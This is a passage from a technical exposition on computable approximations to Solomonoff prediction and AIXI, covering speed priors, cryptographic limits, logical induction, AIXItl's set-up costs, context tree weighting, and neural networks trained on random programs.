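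S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

In S_Kt, doubling a program's running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its length. The next table compares two programs that print the same data. One is 10 bits long and runs for 2³⁰ steps, and the other is 20 bits long and runs for 2¹⁰ steps.

| Prior | Share of the short, slow program | Share of the long, fast program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
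| M | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 1,024 to 1 for the short program |
| S_Fast | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | equal |
| S_Kt | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 1,024 to 1 for the fast program |

Despite its name, S_Fast favours speed over brevity less than S_Kt does.

Running times grow with the data, so the comparison between programs changes as more data arrives. If two programs print the same sequence, one in n steps and the other in n² steps, the slower one loses a further factor of a million in relative weight by the millionth bit. Filan and colleagues prove that in the long run only the fastest programs matter in S_Kt, as Schmidhuber had shown for S_Fast. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* explains that, for S_Fast, the number of slowly computable continuations can't make up for the advantage of the quicker ones.

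Schmidhuber derived his prior from a postulate stated in *The New AI*: all data that no method can compute within time t must have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues prove that this total is at most 1/t for S_Kt, so data that take more than a trillion steps to produce share at most a trillionth of the probability.

Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so all the strings of a million bits together have a probability of at most one millionth under S_Kt. M also loses some probability at every string, but a speed prior loses all of it as the strings get longer, so infinite sequences have probability zero. The prior therefore can't be restricted to programs that print for ever and then normalised, because the total probability of those programs is zero. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* accepts this as a claim about the universe, whose history so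 far has at most an even chance of continuing beyond what the current phase can compute. A forecaster who only wants to predict the next bit can ignore the loss and compare the values for x0 and x1, which both remain positive.

### What speed priors predict and what they cost

A speed prior is computable because the procedure for approximating it has an error bound, which the dovetailing procedure for M lacks. After k phases, all later phases together can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast(x). The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know which programs will never print anything, because any program that has printed nothing so far can add only a little later. Ten phases take 18,434 steps and determine S_Fast(0) and S_Fast(1) to within one thousandth.

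S_Kt is much harder to compute. After k phases, the remaining contributions may total as much as 2/(k + 1), mainly because so many long programs run quickly. Reducing the error to one thousandth therefore requires 1,999 phases, or about 10⁶⁰⁵ steps.

Longer strings require more phases because their probabilities are smaller. For a string x of n bits, S_Fast(x) may be as small as about 2^(−2n), and the method of Filan and colleagues needs about 2n phases to approximate it to within, say, 10 per cent. S_Kt(x) may be as small as about 2^(−n), which is larger, but their method needs about 2ⁿ phases to approximate it. The number of steps is exponential in the number of phases, so it is exponential in n for S_Fast and doubly exponential in n for S_Kt. For a string of 20 bits, leaving out smaller factors, these estimates are 2⁴⁰ steps for S_Fast and 2^1,048,576 steps for S_Kt.

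In return, the forecaster gets a guarantee for every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. Suppose that a program of 1,000 bits prints the first n bits in n² steps. After a million bits, S_Kt gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−1,000)/10¹², or about 2^(−1,040). The number of wrong bets is again at most 2 ln 2 times the exponent, or 1,441 in the first million bits. For S_Fast the exponent is 2,040 and the bound is 2,827. For M the bound was 1,386 for a sequence of any length. The bounds for the speed priors grow only with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the data adds less than three to each.

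The two priors differ on random data. S_Kt also predicts well if a program can estimate the source's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues compare it with a forecaster who knows the source. If that forecaster has an expected loss of L over the first n bits, the expected loss from using S_Kt is larger by at most

2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Suppose D is 100, an invented value, and the informed forecaster makes 300,000 wrong bets in a million. Then S_Kt makes at most about 11,150 more.

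The proof does not work for S_Fast, because S_Fast counts program length twice. A program that copies n random bits must contain all of them, so it contributes about 2^(−2n) to S_Fast, whereas a fair coin gives the string probability 2^(−n). The difference of n bits allows an error at every step, so the bound is useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast lacks the guarantee for random sources, but leave the question open. *The New AI* claims that the original speed prior predicts near-optimally if it dominates the distribution that generates the data, which is a much narrower condition.

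Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Suppose a polynomial-time program approximated one of them to within 10 per cent. We could use it to build a diagonal sequence by always choosing the bit whose extension has the smaller estimated value. The prior would then give each chosen bit at most 55 per cent of the probability it gives to the two extensions together, so its value for the first n bits would be at most 0.55ⁿ. But because the approximating program runs in polynomial time, the sequence would also have a polynomial-time program. A speed prior's value for such a sequence falls no faster than one over a polynomial, which contradicts the 0.55ⁿ bound for large n. The argument works for any relative error below 100 per cent.

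| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for polynomial-time sequences | errors grow at most with log n | errors grow at most with log n |
| Guarantee for random polynomial-time sources | open | extra loss as above |
| Time for an arbitrary string of n bits | at most exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| Time along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | at most exponential |
| Polynomial time on all strings | impossible | impossible |

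S_Fast can be computed in polynomial time on the sequences it learns, as the fourth row shows, because its value on them stays relatively large and fewer phases are enough. But the number of steps includes a factor of about 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that generates the data. This factor counts as a constant because it does not grow with n, yet it is about a trillion for a 20-bit program and about 10⁶⁰² for a 1,000-bit program. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a finitely computable speed prior of fixed length, on the grounds that running every program for every amount of time is impractical.

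### Why efficient prediction would break ciphers

All these predictors are slow because they search through programs, and cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the search. A function is *one-way* if a program can compute it quickly, but no efficient program, given the output for a random input, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems hard. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, a famous open problem.

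A 1990 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin implies that efficient programs can extrapolate all efficiently generated data only if one-way functions do not exist. "Efficient" here means in polynomial time, with coin tosses allowed.

The argument uses *pseudorandom generators*, which expand a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers have proved that any one-way function can be used to build such a generator. Suppose an efficient predictor could guess the next bit of the generator's output correctly noticeably more than half the time. On real coin tosses it would be right only half the time, so its success rate would distinguish the two. An efficient predictor therefore can't do noticeably better than chance on the generator's output.

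M would learn the same data quickly. If the seed has 256 bits and the generator's program has 1,000 bits, a program of about 1,256 bits prints the whole output, and M makes at most about 1,740 wrong predictions. An efficient predictor would make about 500,000 over a million bits. The data are simple in Solomonoff's sense and their program runs fast, but finding the seed is hard.

The predictors described above can't avoid this difficulty. S_Fast has the factor 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ includes the seed's length. The rule that admits programs of up to log₂ n bits is efficient, but it wouldn't admit a 1,256-bit program until bit 2^1,256.

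Impagliazzo and Levin also showed how to extrapolate data if there are no one-way functions. Suppose a program turns random input bits into data within a polynomial time limit. The function from the input to the first n bits of data is easy to compute, so, without one-way functions, an efficient program can typically find an input that would have produced the observed history. With more work, it can choose almost evenly among all such inputs. The forecaster picks an input this way, runs the data-generating program on it, and sees which bit comes next. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the next bit's probability.

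Even without information about how the data arose, the forecaster can use the reference machine itself, with random input and a time limit, as the data-generating program. This is a version of the cut-off prior, and it dominates every source within the limit. The forecaster would get the benefit of all the programs without running each of them. The guarantee covers typical histories, so it may fail on rare ones.

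In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-limited version of K is hard to compute for a noticeable share of random strings. This version is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial number of steps. In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima used Impagliazzo and Levin's extrapolation method to construct general learning algorithms that work if one-way functions do not exist.

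If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no faster computer or better algorithm will turn a time-bounded Solomonoff prior into an efficient predictor of everything that efficient programs generate. The diagonal argument alone is weaker. It shows that a predictor for all polynomial-time sequences can't itself run in polynomial time, but it leaves open that a predictor with a fixed time limit could learn every sequence computable within a smaller limit, using moderately more computation. The cryptographic argument applies even when the forecaster knows the single fast generator that produces the data and lacks only the seed.

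### Logical induction

A forecaster can also keep revising its beliefs so that they become universal only in the limit, instead of limiting the programs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this for mathematical statements. It assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, such as arithmetic's, and revises them every day while a slow process proves theorems. It can be confident of a theorem long before that process proves it.

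"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a market price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 50 per cent means a price of 50 cents. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Most of a logical inductor's mathematical properties follow from this condition.

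The program builds its list of efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a trader's program doesn't produce a valid trade within its limit, the trader does nothing that day. No program can list exactly the total computable functions, but the time limits ensure that every trader on this list has a defined action every day. Only the first n traders take part on day n, much as longer programs joined the vote one after another. The program combines their trades, giving later traders smaller weights, and searches for prices at which the combination can gain at most a tiny amount.

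The procedure begins with an empty history and can set the first day's prices. Those prices hardly matter, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Setting every price to zero on day 23, for example, would not violate the condition.

Logical induction can be applied to sequences by adding symbols to the language for an infinite series of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. For any string x, one sentence then states that the bits begin with x, and its price converges to a limit, P∞(x). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞(x) is always at least a fixed positive fraction of M(x), so the limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure. These prices also form a proper measure, with no lost probability, that is a universal predictor.

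A simpler result shows how trading enforces such a lower bound. If the axioms can't refute a sentence, a trader with $1 can buy one share in it when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1 in total, and each might still pay $1. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so the limiting price must be above zero. The bound for M requires more elaborate strategies.

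*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes logical inductors as computable approximations to a distribution that strictly dominates M. Their limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives that set probability zero. Such a completion settles every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, and one can use it to build a consistent guesser.

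A computable process can produce a universal predictor without contradicting the diagonal argument. The prices on any given day are computable, but they become universal only in the limit, and the limiting prices are not computable. A forecaster who uses the prices of day n to predict bit n follows a computable rule, so that rule has a diagonal sequence like any other.

The process contains a version of its own diagonal sequence. For each n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A program can check whether the sentence is true once day n's prices are known. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, so these same-day prices never converge to the truth. Over time, though, the price of any one of these sentences converges to $1 if the sentence is true and to zero if it is false.

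Again, no program can compute in general how long to wait. Suppose one could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a later day on which the price is too low. One search would always succeed, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory as strong as arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

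## AIXItl and the cost of its start

An agent must choose actions as well as predict. In each cycle, *AIXI*, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, takes an action and then receives a perception, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print perceptions, and a program of k bits has weight 2^(−k), as in M. AIXI uses this mixture to average over possible perceptions and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, assuming that it will take the best action at every later step.

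Suppose the mixture contains only two hypotheses about a pair of levers. Under both, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Lever B gives a reward of 1 every time under the first hypothesis, which has weight 0.3, and nothing under the second, which has weight 0.7. An agent that pulls B once learns which hypothesis is true and can use the better lever from then on.

| Cycles left | Expected total from always pulling A | Expected total from trying B first |
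|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

The agent pulls A if it has one or two cycles left, but tries B if it has three or more, because the information is then worth more than the expected loss on the first pull. AIXI makes the same calculation with every program that fits its history and every course of action up to the horizon.

### Ties between actions

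Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, we could write an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent takes the actions the program computes, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from them. By assumption, AIXI would never depart, so it would receive no reward and would learn to expect none. But this environment has a positive weight in the mixture, say one millionth, and its weight never falls below that, because the environment fits everything AIXI perceives. The expected reward for departing would therefore always be at least a millionth of the largest possible reward. Once AIXI expected less than that from its usual actions, it would depart, which contradicts the assumption.

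A program can still approach the expected reward of each action in the limit, using estimates that can rise or fall. If the true values of two actions are 0.70 and 0.60, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on the better action. If both values are exactly 0.70, the ranking of the estimates may keep changing forever, and the program's choice may change with it. Either action would do, but the program can't distinguish a tie from a difference that is still too small to detect.

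*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment that uses this. The environment is built from a question of the form "does every search in this infinite list succeed?", a Π₂ question in the arithmetical hierarchy. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Action α selects the ith search with probability 2^(−i), then gives the same rewards as β if that search succeeds and no reward if it fails. The actions tie if every search succeeds, and otherwise β is better. The choice of an optimal agent that prefers α in a tie therefore answers the question, but no program can answer all such questions, even in the limit. If only the 20th search fails, β is better by less than one part in a million.

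An agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best one avoids the difficulty. Let the margin be 0.01, and let the program change its choice only when another action's estimated value is more than 0.005 higher. Once all the estimates are within 0.001 of the true values, the program changes its choice at most once more, and the final choice is within the margin. Leike and Hutter use a similar rule to prove that for any fixed margin there is a limit computable version of AIXI whose expected reward is always within that margin of the optimum. The margin can also shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

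Their abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the proofs are more specific. Hutter originally defined expected reward over an infinite horizon to count only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and lets the environment continue forever without further rewards. This definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent takes the second. The definition also makes AIXI harder to compute, for the same reason that the measure mixture is harder to compute than M. On a specially built reference machine, even actions within 1/9 of the optimal value are not limit computable.

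Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that counts every reward, and their positive result applies to the new definition. For exactly optimal actions under it, they prove that AIXI is not computable and that a program with a halting oracle can approach its actions in the limit. The environment with the infinite list of searches shows that ties can make such a program necessary, but the agent there already knows the environment, so this does not prove that AIXI's own mixture produces such ties. Hutter wrote in his 2003 article that a program's guesses eventually converge to AIXI's exact action, which does not follow if ties can occur.

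### From limited hypotheses to limited policies

An agent that is only limit computable never knows when to stop calculating and act. Hutter first considered limiting the environment programs to l bits and t steps, as the cut-off prior does. The resulting agent is computable, but it still has to work through every sequence of actions and perceptions up to its horizon. With Y possible actions, X possible perceptions and a horizon of h cycles, each decision takes about

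(Y × X)^h × 2^l × t steps.

If an agent has two possible actions and two possible perceptions and looks ten cycles ahead, the first factor is about a million. With the same agent, l = 40 and t = 1,000, a computer that performs a trillion steps a second would take more than 36 years to make one decision.

Hutter rejected this design because its guarantee is weak even when the agent has a generous amount of time. In chess, for example, the agent would be at least as good as any player that searches all continuations by brute force within time t, but such players are very poor. The guarantee doesn't cover good chess programs, which take shortcuts.

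Hutter therefore put the limits on *policies*, which are programs that choose actions, instead of on hypotheses about the environment. A policy may use any shortcut and may store results from one cycle to the next. The agent runs all the short, fast policies and follows the best one. To find the best, it would have to know each policy's expected reward under the full mixture, which no program can compute. So he required every policy to output a rating alongside its action, as an estimate of its own expected reward from that point on.

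A policy that printed an enormous rating in every cycle would always win, so Hutter admits only policies with a proof that they are what he calls *valid approximations*. A policy is a valid approximation if, in every cycle and after every possible history, its rating is no higher than its true expected reward under the mixture.

Such proofs are possible because a program can approach expected reward from below, just as it can approach M. Suppose a policy follows a fixed plan and, within its time limit, finds environment programs that fit the history, have a total weight of 0.001, and would each give a reward of at least 50 under the plan. It can then print a rating of 0.05. The environments it hasn't examined can only raise this value, since AIXItl requires nonnegative rewards. (The rating omits the division by the probability of the history, which is the same for all candidates.) AIXItl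 needs only such lower bounds, so it doesn't need a bound on the remaining error.

### The algorithm

Before it starts, AIXItl needs three numbers: a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per cycle, and a proof length, which Hutter writes as l_P. It also needs a formal system with axioms and rules of inference. The first three steps happen once, before the first action:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in the formal system, that some policy is a valid approximation. Keep the policies for which it does.
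2. Discard every policy longer than l bits.
3. Modify the remaining policies so that any policy that has not finished after t steps in a cycle stops, with a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.

The agent then repeats three further steps in every cycle:

1. Run every remaining policy on the actual history, continuing from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
2. Take the action of the policy with the highest rating.
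3. Receive the next perception.

The proofs cover all possible histories, so the agent never has to revisit them. Ties between policies aren't a problem, because the ratings are finite strings of digits that the policies have already output. The agent can therefore always finish comparing them and choose the first of the tied policies.

AIXItl limits the length and running time of candidate policies, and considers only those with a proof of validity. The ratings still estimate expected reward under the full mixture, which contains environment programs of every length and speed. AIXItl is often described instead as AIXI with a restricted set of hypotheses. A short wiki entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses below a certain length and running time, a design Hutter considered and dropped.

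The difference matters when the environment is slow. Hutter gives the example of a task, such as computing the digits of π, that can be done by either a short, slow program or a long, fast one. A policy can use the fast program, and if a proof shows that the two are equivalent, the policy's rating can include the short program's large weight without the short program being run. A mixture restricted to fast hypotheses would leave the short program out.

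In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) describes AIXItl as Yudkowsky does, as an agent with limited hypotheses, and the greater power in the title is relative to that agent. Katayama's own agent has no limit on the length of its environment programs. They are written in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus, so none of them can stall the calculation. A program can therefore compute the expected reward of each action to any precision, even though the mixture is infinite.

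Ties between actions remain a problem for this agent, because comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama removes them by choosing the last digits of every program's weight at random, so the probability that two actions have exactly equal values is zero. Any language of the kind this agent uses still leaves out some computable environments, because no program can list exactly the total computable functions.

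### What the set-up costs

Checking one string of l_P bits takes time of order l_P², and there are 2^(l_P) strings. The set-up therefore takes time of order

l_P² × 2^(l_P).

Each later cycle runs at most 2^l policies for t steps each, which takes time of order t × 2^l. The next table sets the unknown constant factors to 1 and again assumes a trillion steps a second, with t = 1,000.

| Bits | Set-up, if this is the proof length l_P | One cycle, if this is the program length l |
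|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 29 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 130 years | 37 years |
| 100 | 400 trillion years | 40 trillion years |

In practice, l_P has to be much larger than l, although the columns look similar. A proof that a policy is valid must state the claim it proves, which includes the policy's whole program and definitions of the reference machine and the mixture. Sixty bits are fewer than eight characters of text, too few for such a proof. With l_P at 1,000 bits, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

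If l = 20 and l_P = 60, for example, the agent would spend 130 years on set-up and then act about a thousand times a second. It would need about four trillion cycles before it had spent as long acting as preparing. Hutter likewise notes that the set-up time in his own bound doesn't grow with the number of cycles, so it becomes negligible in the long-run average, but over any reasonable lifetime it is much larger than the time spent acting.

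AIXItl's own program is very short by comparison. It has to contain the three limits and a fixed procedure, so its length grows only with the logarithm of l × t × l_P, and nearly all of the resources AIXItl needs are computing time.

### What the optimality theorem compares

Hutter's abstract describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent with time limit t and length limit l. The theorem itself is narrower. It concerns every policy p that meets three conditions:

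- p is at most l bits long.
- p takes at most t steps per cycle.
- The formal system has a proof, of length at most l_P, that p is a valid approximation.

AIXItl is then "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p, by which Hutter means that its rating is at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. This follows immediately because AIXItl adopts the highest rating among all such policies, but its running time is about 2^l times theirs. Hutter points out that there may be no agent limited to time t that is at least as good as every other agent with that limit, just as no computable measure dominates all the others.

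The theorem compares ratings, which can be far below the expected rewards they estimate. The following example uses invented numbers for three admitted policies in one cycle.

| Policy | True expected reward | Rating | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.05 | left |
| B | 0.06 | 0.06 | right |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | left |

AIXItl goes right because B has the highest rating. Policy C is by far the best, but it can't compute a justification for its choice in time, so it prints a rating of 0. The theorem still holds even though AIXItl doesn't follow the best policy.

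A high rating in one cycle also doesn't guarantee that the agent will receive that much reward. Suppose a policy correctly prints a rating of 5 in the first cycle, because following it would bring a reward of 5 in the third. In the second cycle it runs out of time and receives a rating of 0, so AIXItl switches to another policy with a rating of 1 and never receives the reward of 5. Both policies are valid, because neither rating was too high for an agent that kept to that policy, but AIXItl switched between them.

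Hutter lists a related limitation. One policy may steer the environment into a situation for which that policy is specialised, and a different policy may be unable to continue from there, much as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game. He expects little trouble when the agent's life divides into separate episodes, since the agent can change policies between them.

Hutter also lists two gaps in the comparison class. Some policies may act well but need an unreasonable amount of time to justify their actions with a high rating. He doubts that good decisions above a certain level of complexity are ever entirely separate from some form of justification, but concedes that the justification may not translate into an estimate of expected reward. Other policies may be valid but have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than l_P.

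The remaining item on Hutter's list is the factor 2^l, which he calls unreasonably large. His discussion of encrypted messages illustrates how large it can be. A common form of encryption uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. A policy with one of the primes built into its program can decrypt messages fast enough to be a candidate. If the public number has 2,048 bits, the prime has about 1,024, so l must exceed 1,000 to include this policy, and a cycle may take more than 2^1,000 × t steps. Hutter says that a long enough set-up would in theory let AIXItl find the primes once and for all, but that no practical set-up would be long enough.

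### Whether AIXItl escapes the objection

AIXItl can start because its list of candidates is finite, a program can check each proof, and the comparison of ratings always ends. It needs no infinite sum or normaliser, so it is a counterexample to the claim that a forecaster or agent of this general kind cannot begin.

AIXItl's first action depends on choices that someone must make before the algorithm runs. One is l_P, the limit on proof length. If l_P is too small, no proof of validity fits within it, so the list of candidate policies is empty and the agent has no first action. If l_P is a little larger, the only admitted policies may be trivial programs that always print a rating of 0, and the first action is then arbitrary. Someone must also choose the horizon and the reference machine. The reference machine determines the weights of the environments, and therefore which ratings are valid.

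Weak axioms also exclude policies that stronger ones would admit. Inconsistent axioms are worse because they prove everything, including the validity of a policy that prints an enormous rating in every cycle. If such a proof fits within l_P bits, AIXItl will follow that policy forever.

AIXItl can start after a finite computation, but it doesn't have the same guarantees as AIXI. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) states that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as t and l grow without limit. In his 2003 article, he says only that he expects this "in some sense". For any fixed limits, AIXItl is computable, so we can build an environment that rewards only actions different from AIXItl's, and AIXItl will receive no reward there.

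The idea does not require the long set-up. Hutter mentions a variant in which each policy proves its rating afresh in every cycle, for the actual history only, and prints 0 if it fails. These policies are easy to admit because their validity is evident from how they work. He also suggests replacing the blind search through all strings with heuristic search or advanced theorem provers. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a related procedure that lists proofs in order of length and runs the fastest program it has found so far while it searches for better ones. An agent built this way could act in the first cycle using one trivial policy, then admit others as their proofs appeared.

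That would remove the wait before the first action, but the early actions would be based on little computation, much like a forecast read from the dovetailing procedure after a few rounds. Hutter remarked in 2000 that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level", although he considered it progress to have reduced the problem to questions about computation.

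## Exact mixtures over small classes, and trained networks

A mixture over an enormous number of hypotheses can still be quick to compute if the hypotheses share most of their parts. *Context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, is an example. Under each of its hypotheses, the next bit depends only on the last few bits. The method computes the mixture over all of them exactly, without a search through programs or a long set-up like AIXItl's.

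### Context tree weighting

In the simplest hypothesis, the past doesn't matter and every bit is the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The method predicts such a coin with the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate*. After a zeros and b ones, the probability of a 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The first prediction is therefore one half. After 000, the probability of another 0 is 3.5/4, or 7/8, whereas Laplace's rule gives 4/5. The estimate is a mixture over every bias between 0 and 1, but the forecaster can compute it from just two counts.

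The other hypotheses use different coins after different recent histories. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three coins. If the last bit was a 1, the next is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the last two bits were 10, the probability is 0.3, and if they were 00, it is 0.5. We can draw this hypothesis as a tree that splits on the last bit, then splits again on the bit before it if the last bit was a 0. Each leaf has its own coin.

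The forecaster doesn't know which tree is right, so it fixes a maximum depth D and mixes all the trees up to that depth. Each tree is either a single coin or a split with a shallower tree on each side. Raising D by one therefore squares the number of trees and adds one.

| Maximum depth | Trees in the mixture | Nodes to update for each new bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 |
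| 4 | 677 | 5 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 6 |

At depth 20 the number of trees has more than 185,000 digits, but the forecaster still updates only 21 nodes for each bit.

The weights come from a code for trees, which has a 1 for each split and a 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth. A tree with a k-bit code gets weight 2^(−k). With a maximum depth of 2, the single coin has code 0 and weight 1/2, and the other four trees have three-bit codes and weight 1/8 each. The weights add up to 1 for every maximum depth, so the mixture needs no normaliser.

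To calculate the mixture, the forecaster keeps one large tree with a node for every recent history of up to D bits. Each node stores how many 0s and how many 1s have followed its history. From these counts the forecaster works out KT, the probability that a single coin would give to those bits under the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate. It then works upwards from the longest histories, where P is just KT, and calculates for every other node

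P(node) = ½ × KT(node) + ½ × P(0-branch) × P(1-branch).

The value at the top is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. The formula covers every tree because P for each branch is already an average over all the trees that could grow there, and the product of two averages is the average over all the pairs. At depth 5, one multiplication at the top covers 677 × 677 = 458,329 pairs, and the KT term covers the one remaining tree. A new bit changes the counts only at the nodes that match the recent past, one for each length from 0 to D. The other nodes keep their stored values, so the time per bit is proportional to the depth.

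Even at depth 1, this method quickly learns the alternating sequence that Laplace's rule never learned. Suppose the data are 101010 and the bit before them was a 0. A single coin gives the data a probability of 5/1,024. The tree that splits on the last bit uses one coin after a 0, which has come up 1 three times, and another after a 1, which has come up 0 three times. Each coin gives its three bits a probability of ½ × ¾ × ⅚ = 5/16, so together they give 25/256, 20 times as much as the single coin. The split tree therefore has 20/21 of the total. The split tree predicts a 1 next with probability 7/8, the single coin gives ½, and the mixture gives 6/7.

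Veness and colleagues bound how much worse the mixture predicts than a forecaster who knows the tree and its biases, assuming that one of the trees, with fixed biases, generates the data. For the three-coin tree and a maximum depth of 3, the mixture's expected score over the first million bits is at most about 36 points worse on the base-2 logarithmic scale. Five of these points come from the length of the tree's code, and the rest from estimating the three biases. The estimation part grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, whereas M's extra loss on a computable source never exceeds a constant.

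The method is easy to start. All the counts begin at zero, so the first prediction is exactly one half. It needs D earlier bits as context, so Veness and colleagues set aside the beginning of the data to provide them.

In exchange, the forecaster cannot learn any pattern that depends on more than the last D bits. Suppose the data repeat 30 zeros followed by a 1, and D is 20. The history of 20 zeros occurs 11 times in each cycle, and a 1 follows it only once. The forecaster's probability of a 1 after that history approaches 1/11, so it will predict 0 every time and miss every 1. A depth of 30 would solve this case. But if each run of zeros is one longer than the last, no fixed depth is enough, although a very short program can print the sequence.

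### An agent that uses context trees

Veness and colleagues used context trees to build what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent encodes its actions and perceptions as bits and keeps a separate context tree for each bit of a perception. It uses its past actions as context but doesn't predict them.

AIXI also has to search through all possible futures. In noughts and crosses, one of the test problems, the agent has nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, because each of the nine squares can be empty or hold either symbol. Looking two cycles ahead would mean considering more than 31 billion combinations, even without the rewards. The agent instead samples futures by simulating an action, drawing a perception at random from the mixture, and repeating this up to a fixed horizon. It averages the rewards over many such runs, trying promising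 actions more often but never stops trying the others. The agent can stop sampling at any time and take the action that looks best so far. Stopping early makes its planning less accurate, but the probabilities it samples from are exact, unlike the early estimates from the dovetailing procedure.

The tests covered nine small problems, including noughts and crosses, mazes in which different places look the same, a simplified form of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Veness and colleagues call the results encouraging. They note that finding the best policy for each problem is not difficult if one knows the rules. The agent had to learn the rules from experience while also looking for a good policy.

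Its guarantees hold for environments in which the next perception depends, in a fixed way, only on the last n cycles. For any fixed policy, the agent's estimates of expected reward then converge to the true values if its context trees are deep enough. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible, though Veness and colleagues concede that their argument for this is not completely rigorous. In practice, they give the agent a short horizon, which can keep it from detecting the benefits of exploring, so they sometimes make it explore at random.

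Once the context is in place, the agent gives every bit of its next perception a probability of one half, whichever action it takes, so it can begin with any action. The time to process a cycle doesn't grow with experience, so the agent can run for millions of cycles. But it can't learn that a lever gives a reward on every thousandth pull unless its context goes back that far. AIXI could learn this quickly, because a program that counts to a thousand is short.

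### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to keep a much larger class of programs. They relied on being able to sample sequences from M by running the reference machine on coin tosses, even though M's values are uncomputable. As the number of samples grows, the fraction that begin with a string x approaches M(x).

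They trained neural networks to predict such sequences one symbol at a time, using the logarithmic score as the penalty. A network minimises its expected penalty by predicting with the source's true probabilities. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as the mixture over programs, without listing the programs or adding up their weights.

Some programs stop printing, and training ignores everything after a sequence ends. At each step the network therefore learns only from the sequences that continue, which has the same effect as Solomonoff's step-by-step normalisation.

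A program may also run for ever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. The networks were therefore learning a version of the cut-off prior. The programming language had seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers also studied an uneven distribution over programs, which produced interesting ones 137 times as often. They proved that an uneven distribution can still give a universal prior if there are no cut-offs, a result similar to Sterkenburg's representation theorem.

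The researchers compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes:

- a plain recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward
- an LSTM, a recurrent network with a better way of keeping information for a long time
- a recurrent network with an added stack for storing symbols
- a recurrent network with an added memory tape
- a transformer, the design behind large language models, which can look back at all the earlier symbols in its window.

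Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

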